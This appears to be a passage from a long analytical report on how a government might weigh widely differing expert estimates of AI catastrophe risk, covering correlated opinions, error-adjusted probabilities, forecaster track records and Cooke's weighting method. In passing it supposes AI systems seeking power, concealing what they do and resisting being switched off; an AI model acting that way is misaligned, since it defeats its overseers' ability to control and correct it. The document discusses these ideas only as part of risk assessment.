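AI experts' opinions seem to be correlated. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other cluster see AI as an agent that may resist control. Knowing an expert's cluster lets you guess many of their other answers, so asking another expert from the same cluster adds little evidence.

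About 63% of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the concerned group's argument in the 2023 project that a capable AI might seek power whatever its goals, or knew only the name. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. A low estimate from someone who has never heard the argument is not evidence that the argument fails. But agreement among people who have studied it may come from one shared source, since most of the roughly ten safety researchers in Field's sample had attended the same fellowship in Cambridge. With so few safety researchers, and with 90% of the people Field contacted not replying, the sample is a weak guide to the field as a whole.

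Field concludes that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. This assumes that learning the arguments makes people worry, but some may have learned them because they were already worried. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) suspects that this kind of selection is important. A small, intelligent community has spent years building the case that AI is dangerous, while people who found the idea absurd worked on other things. Less effort has gone into the case against, so it may look weaker than it is.

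A persuasive case for danger is weak evidence if a dedicated community would have produced one whether or not the danger was real. This doesn't show that the case is wrong. A forecaster whom Sempere quotes points out that defenders of evolution, who were right, had similarly well-organised replies to creationists.

New opinions can also come from a single source. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how opinions changed at an event on AI risk at Harvard University. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. The self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. Average confidence also rose, even among participants who kept the same estimate. A pollster who surveyed the newcomers afterwards would find many worried people, but the government should count what they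 heard at the event as one piece of evidence, however many people heard it.

Discussion between experts creates overlap in the same way. According to *When is a crowd wise?* (2014), people who see each other's predictions make more similar ones, and the group's accuracy can fall. If C privately thinks the risk is 0.1% but says 1% out of respect for D and E, the government counts D's and E's opinions twice. The discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on giving weight to other people's opinions, distinguishes an expert's own impression from the estimate they reach after allowing for everyone else's. A government that plans to combine the estimates itself should ask the experts for their own impressions before they meet.

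### The chance that an argument is wrong

Overlapping evidence can't explain why A estimates 0.01% and E estimates 50%. If both started at 1% and judged their evidence reliably, A would become this reassured before a real catastrophe at most about one time in a hundred, and E would become this alarmed by a harmless technology about as rarely. Whether or not a catastrophe happens, one of them will have moved far in the wrong direction, and a mistake in reasoning is a more likely cause than a one-in-a-hundred accident.

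Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out how an estimate should change to allow for such mistakes. Suppose an argument gives a probability x, fails with probability f, and leaves a risk of y when it fails. The corrected probability is

(1 − f)x + fy.

If x is one in a million and f and y are both 1%, the result is about one in 10,000. Almost all of it comes from the second term, fy. When x is already far below fy, lowering it further, even to one in a billion, barely changes the result.

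A failure rate of 1% is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospitals make errors in about 1% to 2% of medicine doses, although they have strong reasons to get them right.

An argument can also fail even when its arithmetic is correct. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within, Lord Kelvin calculated that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old.

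### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

Particle colliders were the main test case for Ord and colleagues. Critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. People had earlier feared that an American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, might produce "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists put that risk below two in a billion per year.

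The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of failing, which is more than a million times the risk they were trying to estimate. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, when the machine had already been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that if such collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it.

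When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, they got a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. The case is often told as a warning, but it also shows that a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, so y may be very small even when f is not.

The physicists Giddings and Mangano gave several arguments that any black holes made by the newer collider would be harmless. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, known physics suggests that they can't lose their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown whether they are dangerous. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, the survival of old, dense stars implies that they would grow too slowly to matter. Each argument is needed only if the previous one fails, and Ord and colleagues praise this structure because it makes f much smaller.

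They still thought the safety report was not enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment, and 6.5 billion people were alive, fy had to be below about one in 7 million. Even if f was one in 10,000, y had to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence. The collider has run since 2008 without a catastrophe, but we would expect that whether the true risk was 10⁻⁴⁰ or one in a million.

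### Correcting the panel's estimates

Suppose each member of the AI panel has an argument with a 30% chance of being wrong. The corrected estimates then depend on the risk of catastrophe if the argument is wrong.

| | Reported | y = 0.1% | y = 1% | y = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.31% | 3.0% |
| B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.37% | 3.1% |
| C | 1% | 0.73% | 1% | 3.7% |
| D | 10% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 10% |
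| E | 50% | 35% | 35% | 38% |
| Mean | 12.2% | 8.6% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| Geometric pool | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

With y at 1%, the correction lowers E's estimate only from 50% to about 35%, but makes A's 31 times higher. To bring E's estimate below the 2% threshold, the government would have to be about 98% sure that E's argument fails. The correction also reduces the conflict between the two averages. Both are now above the threshold, because A's higher estimate lowers the geometric pool less.

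Estimates near 0% or 100% need more support than moderate ones, and Ord and colleagues note that the correction lowers very high estimates. Yampolskiy's 99.99% implies that humanity has a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding disaster. If his argument has a 10% chance of failing and the risk would then be 10%, humanity's chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 9%, or 900 times as high. The correction favours a halt mainly because the threshold for halting is close to 0%, so high estimates can fall a long way and still exceed it.

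Sempere uses similar reasoning against high estimates. Many of the original arguments about AI risk assumed designs that look little like today's systems, and their concepts may not be robust enough to support long chains of inference. He therefore separates the probability that a model gives from the probability that the model is right, and estimates around 10% for "doom". Someone whose argument gives 80%, and who thinks y is 1%, would need to put f at about 89% to reach the same figure. Even with that much doubt, the result would be five times the threshold.

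### Could the correction make anything look dangerous?

The table shows that A's advice changes if y, the probability of an AI catastrophe given that A's reasons for optimism are wrong, is above about 6.6%. But the formula doesn't settle the experts' dispute, because they disagree about y as much as they disagree about x. D would probably say y is at least 10%, and B might say 0.2%.

In some cases y is no higher than x. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has a lottery ticket. You may well have misunderstood how the lottery works, and someone may even have fixed it, but you have no more reason to think they fixed it for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance of winning stays the same. If the correction always raised small probabilities, you would have to believe that every ticket holder had a good chance of winning.

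A related objection is that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the correction might forbid everything. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the expected losses balance. That reply works for pencils because nobody has described how one could cause a catastrophe, whereas people have described how AI could. But a halt could also go wrong in ways its supporters haven't thought of, so a government that corrects A's estimate should apply the same correction to the claim that a halt would do little harm and be temporary.

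*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same worry under the name "Pascal's mugging", in which a sufficiently huge threat outweighs any doubt about whether it is real. The paper argues that very large dangers deserve attention even when the evidence is limited, and it replies to the worry that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer on behalf of D and E, but it doesn't help against A, who thinks the probability is tiny and would say those claims are mistaken.

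People can also overcorrect. *Advancing Certainty*, which uses the collider as one of its examples, argues that those who worry most about overconfidence often end up too uncertain. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be wrong, but point out that partly doubting it changes little. If the argument raises a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should still put the risk at about one in 10 million.

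### The sceptic's reply

A could answer that the 0.01% estimate rests on several arguments rather than one fragile one. People have introduced many new technologies, often amid predictions of disaster, and none has killed a tenth of humanity. The sceptics' earlier points, that small disasters would frighten governments into acting and that killing so many people is hard, also support A. If each of these three arguments has a 30% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is only 2.7%. Even with y at 10%, A's corrected estimate is then 0.28%, well below the threshold, instead of the 3.0% it would be with only one such argument.

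This is a good reply, and it follows the same principle as the layered defence of the Large Hadron Collider. Its weak point is the assumption that the failures are unrelated. The arguments from the record of past technologies and from the expectation of small early accidents both depend on AI behaving like earlier inventions. If an AI system can plan, conceal what it is doing and act against people's wishes, both arguments become weaker at once, so their errors can be correlated just as experts' errors can.

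The historical record is also too short to support 0.01% by itself. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 100 technologies without a catastrophe imply a risk of about 1% for the next one, which is C's estimate. Reaching 0.01% this way would take about 10,000 comparable technologies. A can fairly object that the starting assumption is absurd, because it gives even the bicycle a 50% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. But A then needs a reason to class AI with bicycles. The difficulty of killing 800 million people is the most promising of the three arguments, because it might hold even if AI is unlike any earlier technology.

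## Deferring to specialists or to proven forecasters

A government that can't judge the arguments about AI may prefer to decide whom to trust and adopt their answer. With this panel, that choice determines whether it orders a halt. It orders one if it defers to D and E, the AI safety researchers, whose estimates average 30%. It lets the work continue if it defers to C, the machine-learning researcher, who estimates 1%, or to A and B, the generalist forecasters, who average about 0.06%.

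Few governments will be certain which group to trust. If a government takes the arithmetic mean of the two groups' averages, weighted by its confidence in each group, a weight of only 6.5% on the safety researchers brings the result up to the 2% threshold. With geometric pooling, that weight would have to be about 60%. A government that uses the arithmetic mean therefore needs very strong evidence in favour of the forecasters before it can ignore the safety researchers.

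### More information or better judgement

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons to defer to somebody. They may have more information than you, like a doctor who has seen your scan, or they may be better at working out what information means, like a diagnostician who knows nothing about you until you describe your symptoms.

If an expert knows everything the government knows and more, the government can adopt the expert's probability. An adviser who is only a better judge may lack evidence that the government has, so the government should share that evidence before adopting the adviser's probability.

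Because safety researchers mostly offer information and superforecasters mostly offer judgement, it seems natural to have the researchers brief the forecasters and then use the forecasters' conclusion. The 2023 project on AI risk did something close to this, and the case for concern barely changed the estimates of the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters.

If superforecasters are the better judges, that result should reassure the government. A safety researcher could reply that some knowledge is hard to pass on in a briefing, just as a radiologist can't teach somebody to read scans by listing arguments. The organisers also picked sceptics whose estimates were already below 1%, so we don't know how a typical superforecaster would have responded.

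The government can't avoid choosing between the two groups by trusting both fully and planning to average their estimates if they disagree. *How to serve two epistemic masters* discusses a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that rules this out unless the government is sure the groups will agree. Suppose neither A nor D ever gives an estimate below 0.01%, and A now says 0.01%. If the government fully trusts A, it adopts that number. But it plans to move higher if D gives a higher estimate, and D never gives a lower one. So unless the government is certain that D will also say 0.01%, its own estimate should already be above 0.01%, which means it doesn't fully trust A.

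### How an outsider can compare experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between rival experts. He suggested comparing how well each one answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, and their qualifications, interests, biases and track records.

Several of these tests don't help much with AI. Each side has ready answers to the other's arguments. Counting supporters can mislead if they all rely on the same argument. Qualifications don't separate the sides either, since Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, but disagree sharply about the danger.

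Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the outsider's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can still check whether an eclipse happened when an astronomer said it would. But the outsider needs the whole record, including the failures. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods didn't work especially well but who heavily advertised his successes. A government should therefore prefer forecasts that somebody else collected in advance and scored, including those that turned out wrong.

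### The record on 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament had answers, on subjects including AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant.

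Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a much larger gain than a government could have made by choosing one group over the other.

The groups did differ on AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what actually happened.

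| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
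| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Faster AI progress than expected probably explains all four results. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by perhaps 2:1 to 4:1. A government that began with equal trust in the two groups' views on AI progress would then put between two thirds and four fifths of its trust in the experts. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65:1, but that would be valid only if the results were separate pieces of evidence.

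Later forecasts follow the same pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

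Specialists have also been badly wrong. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Safety researchers can fairly say that people who expected slow progress have been wrong, and that this expectation may partly explain their low estimates of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk more than quadrupled when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070. If A and B quadrupled their estimates, they would be at 0.04% and 0.4%, still well below the threshold. Most of their disagreement with D and E must therefore be about something other than the speed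 of progress.

Superforecasters can point out that they matched the specialists overall without specialist knowledge, and that the experts were further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now, which fits the sceptics' view that society changes more slowly than the technology.

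Neither group can say that the most accurate forecasters share its view of the long-run danger. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none significant. This is only weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because luck strongly affects anybody's score over 38 questions and can hide a real correlation. But it means a government can't yet use short-run accuracy to choose between A and E.

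### Weighting experts by their answers

A government could test every expert and give more weight to those who do well, instead of choosing one group. The best-known method is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis. Calleo (2026) describes it in full in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

Experts first answer calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would on average have one true value below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

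To measure how far an expert departs from this, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ),

where N is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share that should have (5%, 45%, 45% or 5%). The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It is close to 1 for a well-calibrated expert and close to 0 for a badly calibrated one.

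An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The information score on a question is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), where rₖ is the share of all plausible values that interval k covers. The analyst averages this score over the questions. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score. Experts who score below a cut-off on calibration get no weight, and the analyst picks the cut-off that makes the combined forecasts score best.

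Suppose B and D each answer 20 questions about AI. B's ranges cover the middle third of the plausible values and D's cover the middle tenth, with no cut-off.

| | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the range, in its lower half, in its upper half, above it | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| T | 1.8 | 12.4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.70 | 1.76 |
| Weight | 97.6% | 2.4% |
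| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.1% | 10% |

D's ranges were too narrow and missed the truth eight times instead of the expected two. The two experts' mean estimate is 5.05% with equal weights, which leads the government to order a halt, but 0.33% with Cooke's weights, which leads it to let development continue. If B had missed eight times and D only four, with ranges of the same widths, D would have nearly all the weight and the mean would be about 10%.

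Weights this lopsided need good evidence, and 20 questions may provide less than the test assumes, because it treats them as independent. If AI progress is unexpectedly fast, one mistake or piece of bad luck can make an expert miss many questions about it. In Calleo's simulations of questions that shared a cause, the standard test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent ones. If B's and D's 20 questions were equivalent to 12, D's weight would rise to about 16% and the pooled estimate to about 1.6%, not far below the threshold.

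Some evidence suggests that Cooke's method identifies real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored better than their students on technical questions, for both calibration and information. It also criticises comparisons in which Cooke's weights beat simple averaging, because the analysts used the same formula and the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results. A fair comparison would use some questions to set the weights and others to measure accuracy.

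### The missing calibration questions

Cooke's method works best when the calibration questions closely resemble the question being studied. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts answered calibration questions about past changes in food prices before predicting future ones. An expert who understood the past changes could reasonably claim to understand future ones too.

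AI catastrophe has no such counterpart, since no technology has ever killed a tenth of humanity. Questions about benchmark scores test whether an expert can predict what AI will be able to do, but D and A also disagree about whether people could control it and whether it could kill 800 million people. An expert can be excellent at predicting AI's abilities without having any special skill at judging those other questions.

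Smaller disasters are easier to observe, but they may not show which group forecasts better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters and experts both thought a much smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050 more likely than not, so whether one happens will hardly affect how much we should trust either group. It would be more useful to ask them what will follow a first serious accident, such as whether governments will restrict the system within a year or whether a larger accident will occur. We could then check, before a catastrophe, whether early disasters lead to protection as the sceptics expect.

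### Who counts as a specialist

If specialists are people who study how AI could become dangerous, the government should listen to D and E and halt. If they are people who know how to build AI, C qualifies too, and a government that prefers builders could defer to C and continue.

In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, views on catastrophic risk differed by professional group. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated averaged 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among people in industry. The statement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly averaged 1.3 among safety researchers and 2.9 among academics.

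Many of the others hadn't studied the safety arguments. A third of all respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

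Unfamiliarity probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed people's opinions, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test. Safety researchers, in turn, were slightly less familiar with technical machine-learning concepts.

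One of the sharper disagreements between safety researchers and academics was about whether existing machine-learning methods could produce AI that does science better than the best human scientists. Safety researchers averaged 3.6 and academics 2.4. AI's success in mathematics since then supports the safety researchers, though mathematics is only part of science. The groups were closer on policy than on the size of the risk, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

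A government could divide the question among specialists, asking machine-learning researchers how capable AI will become, safety researchers whether people could control it, and experts on pandemics and war whether an uncontrolled system could kill a tenth of humanity. AI researchers have no special knowledge of the last point, on which A's strongest argument depends. Each group should assume the earlier steps have happened when it answers, or the product of their probabilities will be too low.

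### Self-selection

People who think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to work on preventing it, so a survey of AI safety researchers can reflect who joined the field more than how large the danger is. Suppose that of 1,000 researchers, 900 put the risk at 1% and 100 put it at 20%. If 50 of the worried group and 10 of the others go into AI safety, the median estimate in that field will be 20%, although the median among all 1,000 is 1%.

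D and E may still be right. If there is good evidence of danger, people who find it will also become worried and join the field. The government should ask what persuaded them, and whether people who took up the subject for other reasons came to the same conclusion.

The same process affects those who build AI, because people who think the work is too dangerous may avoid it or leave. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, citing his age but also warning about the technology. His departure presumably left the company's remaining staff a little less worried on average.

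Superforecasters aren't a neutral sample either. They qualified by predicting events over short periods, when the safest guess is often that little will change. In the 2022 tournament, predicting no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who habitually expects no change would build a good record on such questions, and would also give low estimates of catastrophe whether or not AI was dangerous.

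### Financial interest

Staff at AI companies often own shares that would lose value in a long halt, which gives them a reason to play down the risk. Safety researchers may be inclined to play it up because they depend on funders who take it seriously. Some critics suspect that company leaders also gain from sounding alarmed, because it makes their products seem powerful. We can't tell from a person's employer alone which way their estimate is biased.

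*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given estimates of about 10% to 25% while continuing to develop AI. A leader who expects rivals to build the same systems can believe the risk is 25% and still continue, because a halt by one company would remove little of it. Continuing therefore doesn't show that the leaders doubt their own estimates, as a critic might claim. In the threshold formula, p is high in this case but e is very small. A government that can halt the whole industry faces a different decision, so it can take the leaders' estimates seriously without concluding that development should continue.

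People with a stake in AI don't always forecast it less accurately. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress, and came closer than many people with less at stake. This may be because they see unreleased systems, the kind of informational advantage that Hall describes. That advantage is much smaller in forecasting whether a future system will kill people, since nobody has seen a system that could.

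A government can partly correct for experts' self-interest by giving more weight to estimates that go against it. An engineer who would lose money in a halt but still estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe provides stronger evidence of danger than a campaigner who gives the same number. Similarly, a safety researcher who concludes that the risk is negligible provides stronger evidence of safety than an investor who concludes the same. This rule can't correct for people who deliberately misreport their beliefs.

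### AI models as forecasters

AI models now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant difference. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. Selecting the best systems mattered, because a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

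The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses such models to forecast catastrophes. Every week, four leading models search the web and submit probabilities with short explanations and a list of their main sources. The dashboard uses the median of the four probabilities. At the launch in September 2026, the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

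According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the models' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% for the next 12 months and 12.3% by 2100. Their median for a catastrophe from any cause was 19% by 2100. Assuming faster progress, with AI capabilities six months later at the upper quartile of each model's own forecast, raised the estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.7%.

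Like people, the models disagree enough to fall on both sides of a threshold. If the threshold is 2%, Opus 5's estimate of 1.5% for 2050 means continuing, while GPT-6 Astra's 7.5% means halting. The four models' estimates are also not independent, because two companies made all four models, which have probably learned from many of the same arguments and surveys. Since the models search the web, they may also find the human estimates that a government wants them to check.

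They have the practical advantage of being able to answer hundreds of related questions without getting tired. The dashboard includes smaller harms, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, and Harford points out that we might learn something about larger risks from observable losses. A record on these questions would be better evidence than a record on elections, but it still wouldn't test forecasts of a catastrophe.

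AI models have a poor record of forecasting AI itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it apparently did so within a few months. If a government turns to AI models because it distrusts superforecasters on this subject, the models may make the same mistake.

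Models are also less reliable at forecasting how a government-ordered halt would change the risk, which is what the decision depends on. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Governments may be more likely to order a halt when the danger is already high, so a halt could be associated with catastrophe even if it reduced the risk.

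The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test whether models can separate cause from coincidence. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what changes as a result, which nobody can do with a real halt to AI. But skill at predicting a game with fixed rules may not carry over to AI policy, where experts disagree about what the rules are.

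## Whether the disagreement shows that no probability is warranted

Averaging the estimates or deferring to some of the experts makes sense only if the estimates contain information about the danger. Some critics doubt that they do. They argue that if well-informed people give answers anywhere from 0.01% to 50%, the answers may reflect only how worried each person is.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* asks readers to imagine cardiologists with the same training looking at the same patient's scans. If their estimates of the risk of heart failure ranged from 0.1% to 99%, we would suspect that something was wrong with the cardiologists.

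### Similar events, theories and guesses

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar events, deriving it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust their judgement. They think none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

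Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident by counting accidents in a reference class, such as other drivers in the same city. The choice of class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can accept. Choosing a class is harder for political events, such as a country leaving the euro. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

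The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that this problem affects personal degrees of belief as well as observed frequencies. The Cosmos Institute applies his point to extinction by AI, which could count as a new technology going wrong, the end of a species, or a change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and we have no basis for choosing among them.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power advanced AI will need from guesses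 about how much the human brain uses, but we can't infer from this whether people could control the result.

The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation rather than models. One idea was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and accidentally wipe out humanity.

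In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where we understand the situation too poorly to calculate them. People now often use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where the evidence doesn't single out one probability or one model to base a decision on.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities to one-off events, such as people landing on Mars before 2050. But they argue that the existing estimates for AI are too poorly supported to justify restricting what people may do.

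### Why a good record may not help

Forecasters who are often right can sometimes earn trust without explaining their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can't work for forecasts of extinction, partly because ordinary scoring barely penalizes overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The first always reports the true probability, and the second does too, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster will score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

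These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under either score, and about 1,000 if every event has a probability below 1%. We can therefore detect whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate the probability of rare events if we ask about enough of them. It is harder to find questions that resemble AI catastrophe, and this also limits Cooke's method.

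Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Because the logarithmic score severely penalises a mistaken 0%, someone who is unsure has reason to choose a number near the top of their range. But they acknowledge in a note that the best strategy is to report the mean of the range. A government trying to minimise its expected loss should also use the mean, so reporting it doesn't bias a decision about a halt.

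### What the numbers are for

Harford asks what anybody hopes to achieve with a p(doom). The psychologist Philip Tetlock improved forecasting by making people define the event, set a deadline and wait to see what happened. This method is of little use for predicting human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast. People also make predictions to start a conversation, get attention or improve their reputation. Harford retells a story about a court astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. When the king asked the astrologer to predict when he himself would die, the astrologer said three days before the king, so the king spared him.

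Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford describes planners in the mainframe computer industry who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, even if a government knew that the probability of an AI catastrophe was exactly 5%, it would still need to know how the catastrophe might happen before it could tell whether to halt training, halt deployment or make companies guard their models better.

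People may also misunderstand how an expert arrived at a number. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most probabilities the public hears, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from an established procedure. If your financial adviser said your savings had a 0.05% chance of disappearing and later admitted to guessing, you would probably be angry, even if the guess was sincere. This is a good reason for experts to explain how they reached a figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is useless to a government that knows it is a guess.

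### What Narayanan and Kapoor recommend

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor told governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that would help even if the risk was negligible. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives examples such as early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against known dangers. They put most of their hope in resilience, which means limiting the damage from a shock and recovering from it.

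Under the threshold formula, even A could support these policies at 0.01%, because their downsides are so small or their other benefits so many. The threshold for a halt is usually somewhere in the middle of the experts' range, so unreliable estimates are a bigger problem for that decision.

One item on their list doesn't follow this principle. They would cautiously promote competition between AI developers, including through open releases of models, although they accept that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would be betting that the danger is small, though they say governments should be ready to change course.

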